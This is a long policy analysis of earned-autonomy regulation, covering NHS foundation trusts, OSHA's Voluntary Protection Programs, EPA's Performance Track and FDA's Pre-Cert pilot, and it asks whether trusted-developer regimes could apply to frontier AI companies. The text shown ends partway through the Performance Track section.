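# Earned autonomy programs and whether trusted-developer regimes suit frontier AI oversight

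## What earned autonomy is and why regulators offer it

Earned autonomy means that a regulator oversees a firm less closely because the firm has demonstrated good practice. The regulator might visit less often, ask for less evidence before a product goes on sale, or give the firm longer to fix a problem before stepping in. Governments have tried this with factories, hospitals and makers of medical software, and some lawmakers and researchers now want to try it with companies that develop AI models. A trusted-developer regime is earned autonomy applied to those companies.

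An earned autonomy program has four parts. Entry criteria set out what a firm must show to qualify. Benefits are the inspections, reports or delays that the regulator drops for firms that qualify. Continued monitoring covers what the regulator still checks at those firms. Revocation removes a firm's status and returns it to full oversight. The program builds on baseline oversight, which is the set of inspections, tests and reports that apply to every firm, trusted or not.

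The English health service currently runs an earned autonomy programme. NHS England's *Advanced Foundation Trust Programme policy framework* limits entry to NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) with strong results on national performance measures, good ratings from the care inspectorate and excellent leadership. Admitted trusts can reinvest past surpluses in capital projects, and officials give them more time to deal with most problems before intervening. Officials still monitor these trusts, which stay in the national league tables, undergo a detailed annual review and have their status reviewed at least every five years. The first six trusts were to have their new freedoms from 1 June 2026, according to HSJ's *NHSE approves first six ‘advanced’ FTs*.

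The English arrangements are weakest on revocation. The program builds on an older legal status, the foundation trust, which has given hospitals extra independence since 2004. As of May 2026, officials could grant that status but could not take it away. In the fact sheet on its *Health Bill* (2026), the government proposes letting officials revoke the status in cases of serious failure, arguing in part that it is a more credible mark of good performance if hospitals can lose it.

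### From responsive regulation to hospital ratings

Much of the theory comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which sought a way past the stale argument between supporters of strong state regulation and supporters of deregulation. They proposed a strategy they call tit-for-tat, in which an inspector starts with advice and warnings, moves to penalties if the firm resists, and eases off when it cooperates. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, with mild measures at the wide base and drastic ones at the narrow top. Regulators seldom use the drastic measures but must be able to. These measures matter even to firms that never face them, because agencies can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks". The book also argues for delegating some regulation to firms, provided the delegation is "neither wholesale nor unconditional". For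 instance, firms could write their own rules, which the state would ratify and then enforce if the firm did not.

Earned autonomy turns the move down the pyramid into a formal status. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, observes that under responsive regulation the regulator assumes virtue until a firm shows otherwise, whereas earned autonomy requires the firm to show it first. Gunningham also finds that tit-for-tat suits regulators who deal with the same firms frequently, since they need to know a firm's circumstances and motives in order to respond to them. But an earned autonomy program rewards firms with fewer dealings, so the evidence behind a firm's status gets older the longer the firm holds it, unless something else replaces the visits.

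Braithwaite himself has been wary of rewards, although responsive regulation later acquired a second pyramid, a "pyramid of supports" for encouraging the best firms to do still better and then pulling laggards towards their standard. Braithwaite (2002) argued that punishment is more useful in regulation than reward. Firms that want something from a regulator with no competitors tend to play games with it, and a reward placed halfway up the pyramid creates moral hazard (presumably because a firm that expects a reward for giving way has a reason to resist first). Regulators may also grow too close to the firms they favour. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, holds that business money will capture and corrupt regulation unless some third party, such as a citizens' group, is included in the process.

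The phrase "earned autonomy" entered English health policy with the *NHS Plan* of July 2000. From April 2001 the government was to label every NHS organisation green, yellow or red each year. Red organisations were those that failed several core national targets, while green ones met all of them and also ranked in the top quarter on a wider set of measures. Green organisations would get lighter monitoring, more freedom over how to organise local services and automatic access to their share of a performance fund. The inspectorate would still visit every organisation, with red ones inspected every two years and the rest every four.

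By 2003, star ratings had replaced the colour ratings. In a written answer to Parliament that October, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 30 October 2003 vol 412 c356W* (2003), the health minister John Hutton said that foundation trusts had grown out of earned autonomy, after officials asked three-star hospitals which freedoms they wanted. The ratings proved too unstable to be a good basis for a lasting status. Public Finance's *Elite hospital policy thrown into chaos by star ratings* (2004) reported that in July 2004 four of the 20 foundation trusts lost the three-star rating on which the policy was based.

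The most careful evidence suggests that the extra freedom did little to improve hospitals, although the government now says earned autonomy drove substantial improvements in the 2000s. *Do Hospitals Respond to Greater Autonomy?* (Verzulli, Jacobs and Goddard, 2011) followed English acute hospitals from 2002/3 to 2008/9 to test whether the gap between foundation trusts and other hospitals widened after the status was introduced. Foundation trusts had healthier finances, fewer MRSA infections and shorter waits, but they had these advantages before they gained the status. By 2008/9 the gap in waiting times had disappeared because the other hospitals had caught up. Only staff's intention to leave showed any sign of a benefit, and it was very small. The subsequent journal article, *Autonomy and performance in the public sector* (2018), also found little evidence that the policy itself had made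 a difference on most measures.

This is self-selection. Firms that volunteer and qualify already differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison credits the program with differences that existed before it. The hospital study measured the effect of holding the status, so it would miss any improvement weaker hospitals made while trying to win it. Verzulli and colleagues attribute the weaker hospitals' catching up to other reforms, such as fixed prices and patient choice, but their data don't settle the cause. Pursuing the status could also do harm. They also cite a 2009 investigation of one foundation trust whose board had concentrated on savings and on securing the status, and had lost sight of its duty to provide acceptable care. NHS England now names Mid Staffordshire, the best-known case of this kind, among the failures that must inform the new program.

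### Three different bargains

Programs with similar names can rest on quite different reasoning. In each, a firm shows good practice and gets something in return, but the regulator has to be right about different things, so evidence for one program may not be evidence for another.

The most modest reason to offer earned autonomy is to move scarce inspectors towards worse firms. An agency that cannot visit every workplace can skip plants where inspectors would find little and send them elsewhere. This helps even if no firm's behaviour improves, as long as the agency correctly identifies the lower-risk sites and uses the time it saves to inspect more dangerous ones.

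The Voluntary Protection Programs are an attempt at this bargain. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presents them as a way to focus its inspections on higher-risk workplaces. Members are exempt from programmed inspections, which are routine inspections chosen by schedule or risk ranking rather than in response to a complaint or accident. To join, a site must apply and pass a rigorous on-site evaluation, and it must be re-evaluated every three to five years to stay in, according to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*.

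This kind of sorting often rests on a folk theory about firms. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses a much-quoted rule of thumb from a public official named Bowles: 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will obey as long as they think the 5 percent will be caught. No systematic research supported those figures. Even if they were right, they would be an argument for visible enforcement, since most firms' good conduct would depend on it. Drawing on three studies of why firms comply, Gunningham similarly finds that enforcement reminds well-meaning managers to check their own conduct and reassures them that they are not fools to comply while others cheat.

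Risk ranking also depends on failures being common enough to count, a weakness that matters a good deal for AI. Gunningham considers it problematic where a regulator can measure only routine lapses and not rare, very damaging events, and gives the financial crisis of 2008–09 as his example. Similarly, an inspector can use a site's injury rate to help predict next year's injuries, but it may be little help in predicting an explosion. Risk ranking may also work better for workplace injuries than for diseases that take years to appear.

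A second kind of bargain rewards firms for doing more than the law requires. The regulator offers public praise, flexibility or less frequent attention, and it benefits only if the firm does more than it would have done anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, was mainly of this kind. Gunningham, reviewing the "beyond compliance" programs of the Clinton years in general, finds that many made only a marginal difference or could not show that they had made any, and that some failed to separate committed firms from those that wanted good publicity. He adds that granting privileges without clear criteria raises problems of fairness under law. He blames design flaws rather than the idea itself, and thinks measurement and outside audits could fix much of this. It is still unclear whether an understaffed agency should spend its time improving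 the best 5 or 10 percent of firms.

The most ambitious bargain replaces review of each product, device or model on its own evidence with review of the firm's processes, culture and record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried this with medical software, which companies update far more often than they redesign devices such as pacemakers. Its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*, a pilot that ran from 2017 to September 2022, dealt with organisations that had shown "a robust culture of quality and organizational excellence". Under the working model that Inside Global Tech described, a certified company could submit less information before releasing a product, or might skip premarket review. The agency hoped to measure five qualities, including patient safety, cybersecurity responsibility and "proactive culture".

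A regulator needs to know much more about a company to stop examining its products than to reassign inspectors. OSHA needs to know that a site is safer than average, but a regulator that stops examining products needs to know that a good organisation will reliably make safe ones, including products unlike any it has made before. The closest concept in the academic literature is meta-regulation, in which the state checks a company's own system for managing risk instead of checking the risks directly. Gunningham finds evidence that meta-regulation improves corporate behaviour, but chiefly in narrow settings such as major hazard facilities, and under demanding conditions. The regulator needs highly skilled specialist staff, and the company needs to be sophisticated and motivated as well as having a receptive culture, which is not enough by itself.

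### What a trusted AI developer might be spared

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. Each law sets its own threshold.

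A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's 2023 approach. The paper reports that the framework covered evaluation, monitoring and accountability, and that it governed decisions about releasing a model rather than earlier decisions about training it.

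A pre-release model evaluation tests one particular model before the public can use it. Testers might check whether the model can give real help to someone building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some of the work is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get the model to misbehave. In 2023, OpenAI used both its own staff and outsiders, including the group now called METR, and published findings in documents called system cards.

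So a safety framework is mostly evidence about the firm, and a model evaluation is evidence about the product. A trusted-developer regime would let the first stand in for some of the second, or for other duties. The candidates are fairly easy to list:

- Repeat evaluations. A developer might test major new models in full but not every update.
- Audits. Outside examiners might check less often whether the company follows its own framework.
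- Waiting periods. A trusted company might release a model without the delay that others face between submitting test results and launch.
- Reporting. The regulator might ask for fewer or shorter periodic reports.
- Liability. The law might offer a safe harbor, meaning protection (usually from lawsuits) for a firm that meets a stated standard.

These benefits serve different purposes. Fewer audits would free examiners for other companies, much as they do at OSHA. A safe harbor is a reward for the firm. If the regulator dropped repeat evaluations or a waiting period, it would be trusting the firm instead of examining the model, and the FDA attempted a similar approach. Reduced reporting is harder to justify, because the regulator would also need those reports to learn that its trust was misplaced.

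There is a reasonable case for reviewing frontier AI developers at the level of the firm. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and they recommend that regulators and third parties oversee companies closely. Their assumptions therefore support firm-level review but do not by themselves justify reducing oversight.

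Some advocates think regulators should not trust any developer. In 2023, three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, published a proposal called "Zero Trust AI Governance". The term comes from computer security, where it means verifying every user constantly instead of trusting some by default. As Narayanan and colleagues summarise it, developers would have to demonstrate compliance at every stage, before and after release, and give outside auditors full access to their systems and data. Even a company with an excellent record would not be exempt.

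The underlying disagreement is about whether a firm's demonstrated practice predicts its future safety well enough to justify checking on it less often. A regulator that grants trusted status is betting that it does, even when the firm has new managers, faces stronger competitors or builds a product it has never built before. The older programs have records that can be used to test that bet.

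## OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs: exemption from routine workplace inspections since 1982

The Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) have run since July 1982. They are the most modest kind of earned autonomy, since OSHA gives up little more than its routine inspections. Federal auditors have examined the programs at least three times, and their main complaint was that OSHA was slow to remove sites that no longer met its standard. It also remains unclear whether membership makes a site safer.

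### From application to removal

OSHA approves individual worksites, not whole companies. To join, a site's managers send the regional OSHA office an application describing the site's safety and health management system, meaning its standing arrangements for finding hazards, fixing them and training workers. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect on 16 June 2026, that system must have seven elements, including management leadership and worker participation. Any union at the site must sign the application or state that it does not object. The union can change its mind at any time, and the site then loses its eligibility.

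The plant also needs a clean history. OSHA rejects a site that has an open investigation or a contested citation, or that has had a willful violation in the past five years. An employee's work-related death also disqualifies a site for five years, while a contract worker's disqualifies it for only 12 months.

Next comes the injury-rate test. The basic formula is:

rate = (recordable injuries and illnesses ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

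A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so the result is the number of cases per 100 workers. If the plant's employees worked 600,000 hours and had nine recordable injuries, its rate was 3.0. A second rate counts only cases in which someone missed work, had their duties restricted or was moved to another job. To qualify for Star, the top status, a site's three-year figures for both rates must be below its industry's average for at least one of the three latest years with published data. OSHA made this test easier in 2008, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Until then, a site had to beat the most recent average. In an industry that is getting safer, a site can now qualify with a rate above that average.

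An evaluation team then visits on a date agreed with the plant. It reads documents, walks through the site and interviews workers in private. When GAO reviewed the program, an initial visit took three to five OSHA staff about four days. Some team members work for other VPP companies, and OSHA trains and appoints them as temporary "special government employees". They can lead the team only when it is evaluating one of OSHA's own offices.

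The plant has 90 days to fix any hazards the team finds. OSHA can use the team's findings for enforcement only if the plant refuses to correct a hazard and the head of the agency approves. This limit gives managers a reason to be open with the team, but it also makes the visit less of a threat than an inspection.

OSHA then decides on the plant's status. The main levels are Star and Merit, and a separate demonstration program is open to sites that want to test other ways of meeting the standard. In 2026 OSHA added two distinctions for long-standing members, Elite and Emeritus.

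| Status | Who qualifies | How often OSHA re-evaluates | Programmed inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | Sites with a good safety system that could reach Star within two years | Every 12 to 18 months, or up to 24 if staff are short | Exempt |
| Star | Sites that pass the injury-rate test and have had every element working for a year | After 30 to 42 months, then every three to five years | Exempt |
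| Elite | Sites with 15 consecutive years in the program and a clean record for the last five | Every seven to eight years | Exempt |
| Emeritus | Former members with 25 consecutive years at Star and a clean record for the last five | Never | Back on the list |

The exemption covers only programmed inspections. OSHA still inspects after every death or catastrophe, which it defines as an incident that hospitalizes three or more workers. It also inspects after formal complaints, referrals, and some informal complaints and reports of severe injury. The plant must follow the same safety rules as other workplaces and report a death within eight hours.

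By 15 February each year, the plant sends OSHA its injury rates and an evaluation of its own safety system. If its three-year rates rise above the benchmark, it agrees a two-year plan with OSHA to bring them down. If an evaluation team finds that part of its safety system has deteriorated, the plant has 90 days to fix it and then spends a year on conditional status. Significant changes in management, processes or products can bring the next evaluation forward. If the site moves or changes owner and fewer than 75 percent of its employees stay, it must leave the program and reapply.

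Revocation is more negotiable. An employee's death does not automatically end a site's participation. OSHA marks the site as inactive and asks it to take down its VPP flag while inspectors investigate. If they issue citations, regional officials meet the managers and decide whether the site should stay in the program. They normally invite a failing site to withdraw before terminating it. A site that withdraws to avoid termination can reapply a year after the enforcement case closes, while a terminated site must wait three years. Termination is automatic when OSHA upholds certain complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers.

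### Three audits

From 2003 OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new sites, and the number of sites more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. GAO then identified 30 sites where 32 people had died between January 2003 and August 2008, and checked how OSHA had responded. After each death, regional staff were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether the site should stay in the program. The program files held no record of any such review, and OSHA did not require staff to keep one.

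The auditors had to piece together events from inspection files and interviews. Five sites had withdrawn, and OSHA had put another five on conditional status. Seventeen had stayed in the program pending their next scheduled evaluation, including one with three separate deaths. Inspectors had not finished investigating the other three. OSHA let one site keep its Star status after citing it for ten violations in connection with a death. Seven were serious, meaning there was a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm, and another concerned discrepancies in the site's injury records.

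The deaths do not show that VPP sites were unusually dangerous. The federally supervised sites probably employed around half a million people over this period, which would mean about one death a year per 100,000 workers, compared with four or five nationally. The comparison is rough because the mix of industries differs and OSHA's list of deaths was incomplete (GAO found a site that OSHA's regional offices had left out). The more serious problem was that a death often had no visible effect on a site's status, even though it is about the strongest evidence a regulator can get that a safety system has failed.

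OSHA also kept sites in the program when their injury rates were above their industry's average. In 2007, 12 percent of sites had at least one three-year rate above that average. One site had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another was still a Star site after four straight years above its industry's average.

Four years later, the Labor Department's own auditors found that OSHA's rules were part of the problem. The Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported that 157 of 1,834 participants, or 9 percent, had injury and illness rates above their industry's average for the latest two or three years. OSHA's policy allowed such a site to stay in the program for up to six years. Establishing that a rate was too high could take three years of data for a large site and four for a small one, which could leave out its worst year. The site then had two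 more years to bring the rate down. OSHA's staff were following this policy in most cases. Of 108 sites with high rates over three years, 75 were on rate-reduction plans and five had withdrawn. For the other 28, OSHA had either recorded no action or admitted that it had not imposed a plan.

OSHA replied that injury rates are only one of many factors and that a site with a high rate is not necessarily failing its workers. This is a fair point about small sites, where bad luck can easily push the rate above average. A site with 50 employees works about 100,000 hours a year, so one injury gives it a rate of 2.0 and a second raises it to 4.0. In 2008, 39 percent of VPP sites had no more than about 100 workers. But the auditors accepted that OSHA had reasons for using three-year averages, and objected instead that it had not justified waiting so long to act at sites that were supposed to be models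 of good practice.

The same audit found 79 participants that OSHA had cited for serious violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals between October 2008 and September 2012. By April 2013, 55 of them were still in the program with no change in status. OSHA had made follow-up visits to only about a third of the 79, and it had not tried to find out why its own evaluations had missed the weaknesses at these sites.

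Evaluations were also late, with 127 sites at least six months overdue even after OSHA supplied corrections to its records. Officials blamed limited resources and budget cuts, which had restricted travel for half of the 2013 fiscal year. The delays matter because evaluations are the main substitute for the routine inspections that OSHA has given up at VPP sites.

OSHA tightened its procedure for handling deaths in May 2013, and this seems to have worked. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017) examined 23 participants that had reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016, and found that staff had followed up properly on all of them. The auditors also investigated and rejected a hotline complaint that officials had ignored a contract worker's death, because the worker had not been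 at a site the program covered.

But OSHA could not be sure that it heard about every contract worker's death at a VPP site. A contractor had to report the death but might not mention that it happened at a participant's site, and OSHA's staff had no usable list of contractors to check. About 12 percent of participants did not have to name their contractors. One participant that did have to name them reported 1,478 contract workers, who had worked more than two million hours, but named none of its 97 contractors. A company can therefore have a good record partly because other companies employ some of the people doing its work.

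The current manual gives OSHA 30 days to mark a site as inactive after a death, up from ten under the 2013 policy.

### What low injury rates can show

OSHA's main evidence for the program is that members have few injuries. For years it told Congress and the public that the average participant's injury rates were 52 percent below its industry's average. Jordan Barab, then OSHA's deputy head, told a House subcommittee in 2012 that VPP was a "necessary and effective" way to reward companies that put safety first. He said visits to member plants had left OSHA's leaders extremely impressed.

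Some employees interviewed by GAO credited the program with better cooperation between workers, managers and OSHA. At one site, it had led managers to deal with several hazards that workers had been trying to get fixed for years. Other employees worried that standards slipped after the first evaluation.

The 52 percent figure is very weak evidence of the program's effect. A site normally needs a below-average injury rate to get Star status, and it is supposed to leave if its rate stays high, so the members' average would be low even if membership had no effect. This self-selection is especially strong because OSHA selects sites using the same measure it later offers as proof of success.

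A better test would follow members and similar non-members from before the members joined. Comparing only members' injury rates before and after joining would not be enough, and could make the program look worse than it is. Some sites qualify after a few lucky years, and their rates would tend to rise afterwards whatever OSHA did.

OSHA commissioned one evaluation, from the polling company Gallup, which reported in 2005. Gallup sent a questionnaire to all 834 sites in the federally managed program. Only 34 percent completed it, and nobody checked the injury data they supplied. Two-thirds of the report dealt with mentoring and outreach, and the study did not account for other factors that might have changed injury rates. GAO concluded that the findings were neither reliable nor valid. OSHA's officials acknowledged the flaws but said they had no plans for another study because they considered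 members' low injury rates the best measure of the program's effectiveness.

Employers report those rates themselves, and the auditors found many errors in them. GAO compared the rates that sites had reported with those that OSHA's teams recorded on their visits, and found discrepancies at 35 percent of the sampled sites that had data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In its 2013 audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General made a similar comparison for 63 sites and found that the two figures differed by half or more at 38 of them. The auditors had not picked those sites at random, so the proportion may not hold for the whole program. They also did not say how often the errors made sites look safer than they were. OSHA still publishes yearly evaluations of members' rates, including one for 2024, and members still evaluate themselves each year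 as part of the process.

Membership may itself discourage honest reporting. If a low injury rate brings a flag, publicity and fewer inspections, managers have a reason to keep injuries off the record as well as to prevent them. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries. OSHA saw the same danger in company bonus schemes, which may give workers a prize if nobody reports an injury that month. In a speech to members printed by the trade magazine ISHN, Barab said that OSHA had banned most such schemes from the program. The 2026 manual allows them again if the site can show that it has taken precautions against discouraging reports.

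### What an exempt site may lose

The best evidence on what inspections do comes from outside VPP. California's safety agency picked some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Because the selection was random, self-selection cannot easily explain the results. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

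An exempt site gives up the chance of this benefit. The loss is probably well below 9.4 percent at a typical VPP site, which already has few injuries and might have waited many years for a routine inspection. The evaluation visits may also provide some of the same benefit. But an ordinary inspector can arrive without warning and issue citations, while an evaluation team comes by appointment to give advice and judge whether the site still qualifies. The California study did not test whether evaluation visits can replace inspections.

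Exempting these sites from routine inspections may save OSHA less staff time than it seems. GAO described an initial evaluation as taking 12 to 20 staff-days on site, not counting work on the application and report, and OSHA has to return every few years. A site with few injuries would seldom rank high on a list of inspection targets, so exempting it may save very little. GAO warned in 2009 that expanding the program was reducing the resources available for checking other workplaces. The visits may still be worthwhile, but their justification has to be something other than saved inspection time.

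The two new distinctions are partly a response to this demand on staff. OSHA says one purpose of Elite status is to save staff resources. An Elite site must keep a clean record and answer extra questions each year, but it may go eight years between visits, so OSHA will rely mainly on the site's own reports. Emeritus status honors sites but returns them to baseline oversight. They stop sending OSHA reports and get no more evaluation visits, but they go back on the list for programmed inspections.

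### The Cooperative Compliance Program

In November 1997, OSHA announced a related program, which a court later stopped. The Cooperative Compliance Program was aimed at roughly 12,000 workplaces with high injury rates, which OSHA planned to put on a list for inspection. An employer could cut its chance of an inspection by 70 to 90 percent by joining the program and adopting a comprehensive safety system, which in some respects had to go further than the law required.

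The US Chamber of Commerce sued. OSHA argued that joining was voluntary and that it was only explaining how it would use its inspectors. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the offer was a rule in practice, because the threat of inspection would make employers feel obliged to accept. The court struck the program down because OSHA had not first published a proposal and invited public comment, which such a rule required. OSHA then targeted workplaces with high injury rates without offering them a program to join.

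The ruling was about procedure, so it did not forbid earned autonomy, but it shows that a regulator can make an offer so hard to refuse that a court will treat it as a command. VPP carries less of this risk because an employer that ignores it faces the same inspections as before. VPP also requires a good record before OSHA lightens oversight, whereas the 1997 Cooperative Compliance Program offered lighter oversight to employers with bad records if they promised to improve.

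### Size, legal footing and survival

VPP has always been small. At the end of 2008, its 2,174 sites made up about one in 4,000 of the country's workplaces, although they employed more than 885,000 people. The number of federally managed sites peaked at 1,720 in 2010 and had fallen to 1,652 by July 2012, according to ISHN's *Growth in Federal VPP sites levels off* (2012). Two years later it was down to 1,534, according to Johnson's *VPP level of engagement in mid-2014* (2014), and OSHA's head at the time blamed tight budgets. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General counted 1,410 participants in September 2016, apparently leaving out state-run programs. The state programs, by contrast, grew from 631 sites in 2008 to more than 760 in October 2020, according to OSHA's *Current VPP Statistics* (2020).

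VPP Corporate, the version for whole companies, has fared worse. It offered large organisations a streamlined way to bring in many sites, but OSHA said in a 2024 filing that interest had dwindled and that it was reviewing whether the scheme was useful. The 2026 manual has only a placeholder for the scheme's rules. For now, OSHA extends trust under VPP almost entirely to individual sites.

When OSHA reissued the manual in May 2026, Congress had never passed a law specifically for the program, although supporters had introduced bills several times, usually under the name Voluntary Protection Program Act. OSHA relies instead on a general provision in the 1970 law that created it, about encouraging employers and employees to reduce hazards. The agency can therefore change the program's rules, or shrink the program, without asking Congress.

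VPP has survived some embarrassing audits and outlasted Performance Track, which the EPA modelled on it. One reason is that its members have their own association, which helps new sites qualify and meets regularly with OSHA's leaders. The association promptly backed the 2026 changes, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). Unions also have less reason to fight the program because each can keep its own site out. OSHA's leaders have continued to support cooperative programs, and in March 2026 the agency added another, a three-step program described in Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Debuts Safety Champions Program for Employers* (2026).

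The small size of the reward probably matters more. If OSHA trusts the wrong site, its workers can still complain and bring in an inspector, and a death still triggers an investigation. Because the exemption left these checks in place, the auditors, who found many cases of misplaced trust, could recommend better records and faster follow-up without calling for the program to end.

None of this depends on showing that VPP prevents injuries, and the same is largely true of OSHA's newest tier, Elite status. OSHA plans to evaluate the tier after five years, and the only reason it gives for why it could end the tier is that too few sites join or manage to stay in.

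## EPA's Performance Track: rewards for environmental leaders, 2000 to 2009

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled Performance Track on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs but expected far more of it. EPA wanted to identify the country's best environmental performers, reward them for going beyond the law, and use their example to improve everyone else. In the almost nine years the program ran, EPA never showed that members performed better than similar facilities outside it, or that joining had improved their performance.

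The idea for Performance Track came from a 1999 EPA report that placed regulated facilities along a bell curve. Environmental leaders were at one end, facilities that failed to meet basic standards were at the other, and a large middle group met the requirements and did little else. According to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), EPA hoped to shift the whole curve. Members would have to keep improving to stay in, ordinary facilities would improve to get in, and inspectors would have more time for the worst facilities.

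EPA's New England office had already tried a more demanding scheme, StarTrack, in the late 1990s. A StarTrack facility audited its own compliance every year, sent the results to regulators, and had an outside party certify its auditing every third year. In return, EPA might spare it routine inspections and promised not to penalise most violations that the facility disclosed and fixed within 60 days. The office wrote to 1,300 facilities, but by 1999 only 15 were taking part, and their managers complained about the cost and about not receiving the benefits. EPA decided that a national program had to be simpler and cheaper to join.

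### Getting in

A facility had to meet four criteria. The first was a clean compliance record, with no criminal environmental conviction in the past five years and few or no significant civil violations in the past three. (Coglianese and Nash describe the limit as none, while EPA's auditors describe it as fewer than three.)

A site also needed an environmental management system, which is a set of procedures managers use to identify the site's effects on the environment, set goals, assign responsibility and check progress. Such a system is evidence of how managers run a site, but it does not limit how much the site can pollute.

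The third criterion was improvement beyond what the law required. An applicant had to show past progress on at least two measures and commit to four goals, or two goals if it had fewer than 50 employees, for the next three years. Applicants chose their own goals, mostly from EPA's list of categories, which included energy use, waste and noise. EPA asked for "significant" goals but did not define how ambitious they had to be. Most members chose areas such as energy, water and waste, where improvements often save money anyway.

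Finally, the facility had to explain how it kept its neighbours informed and responded to their concerns.

The application ran to 29 pages, with more than 50 pages of instructions. A contractor checked each submission for gaps and errors. EPA staff searched the agency's enforcement databases, asked other EPA offices and the Justice Department about the applicant, and then checked again with the enforcement office. If the paperwork was deficient, they helped the facility correct it, sometimes over several rounds. EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications, or 75 percent. Compliance problems were the most common recorded reason for failure, accounting for 31 percent of unsuccessful applications, but EPA's database gave no reason for another 35 percent.

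EPA admitted sites without anyone visiting them first, whereas OSHA sends a team for several days. EPA made about 250 visits to members over the life of the program, enough to reach less than a third of them. These visits revealed problems that were not apparent from the paperwork. Only 6 percent of failed applications had failed because of the management system, but EPA found substandard systems at 15 of the 24 members it visited in 2003. From 2004 it required an independent assessment of each applicant's system, and these problems declined.

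### What members received

Much of the reward was publicity. EPA listed members on its website, wrote to their elected officials, and let them fly a Performance Track flag and use the program's logo. It also made them a low priority for routine inspections and let them file some air pollution reports less often and in less detail. Members could store hazardous waste on site for two or sometimes three times the normal period, and EPA offered faster renewal of water permits. From 2006 they could ask permission to inspect certain hazardous waste tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly.

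EPA could not deliver all of this alone, because states do most of the day-to-day work of environmental regulation. By September 2006, 15 states had agreed to make members a low priority for their own inspections, some with conditions. The others had a reason to hesitate, because EPA judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they carried out.

The regulatory benefits were worth little to most members. In 2004 EPA estimated that the benefits would save members about $700,000 in total over three years, or a couple of thousand dollars for each of the 300 or so facilities then in the program. In a 2006 EPA survey, members ranked regulatory incentives last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

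The makeup of the membership helps explain this. About half the members held no major environmental permit, so lighter permitting and reporting could have made little difference to them. At the end, 142 of the 547 members belonged to five organisations, including 36 Johnson & Johnson sites, 28 run by the holiday company Forever Resorts and 37 post offices. Total membership equalled less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 700,000 American facilities that needed environmental permits.

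### The 2007 audit

The EPA Office of Inspector General examined the program in 2006. Its 2007 report, *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*, is best known for finding that only two of the 30 sampled members that auditors assessed against their goals had met all of them.

EPA replied that these were "stretch goals", which it had encouraged facilities to set even though they might fall short. It added that the sampled facilities had met more than half of their individual commitments, which it called a sign of significant success. The reply has some merit. A facility that sets four goals and has an even chance of meeting each one will meet all four only about one time in 16, or roughly twice in a group of 30. So the figure is about what one would expect from facilities that met half of their goals.

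Neither figure is good evidence of performance, because each facility chose its own goals, and one that aimed low could look better than one that aimed high. EPA did not validate members' progress reports, although its published totals excluded any numbers its staff did not trust. Missing a goal was not grounds for removal, and a member's status was at risk only if it failed to make any progress. Facilities that met a goal might also have done so without the program.

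The auditors also checked members' regulatory records in an EPA database, which listed 500 member facilities (more than the official count, because it sometimes split one site into several). Twenty of them had a current significant violation. Over the previous five years, 126 had received a notice of violation and 40 had paid penalties totaling about $6 million. One member had faced seven formal enforcement actions in five years but had no current significant violation, so EPA's main test of compliance could miss a poor record.

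Some violations are unsurprising in a group of large industrial plants, and EPA wanted members to find and report their own. But the program's staff could not tell which violations members had disclosed and which inspectors had discovered. EPA planned for self-auditing, backed by independent audits, to make traditional inspections "largely unnecessary" for members, and it could not judge whether this was working without knowing who found the violations.

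The EPA Office of Inspector General reported that, as of August 2006, EPA had asked 45 members to leave, 20 for failing to submit reports and 25 because of their management systems, but none for compliance violations. Coglianese and Nash list non-compliance among EPA's reasons for ending memberships, but they count refusals to renew along with removals. Over the program's life, EPA removed or declined to renew 82 facilities. By 2013, after three decades, OSHA had terminated only 22 sites, although it also presses failing sites to withdraw.

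Most usefully, the audit compared members with other facilities in the same industries. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average. Of 35 with compliance data, 22 had fewer problems than average and 13 had more. EPA said this confirmed that its members "lead their peers in environmental performance".

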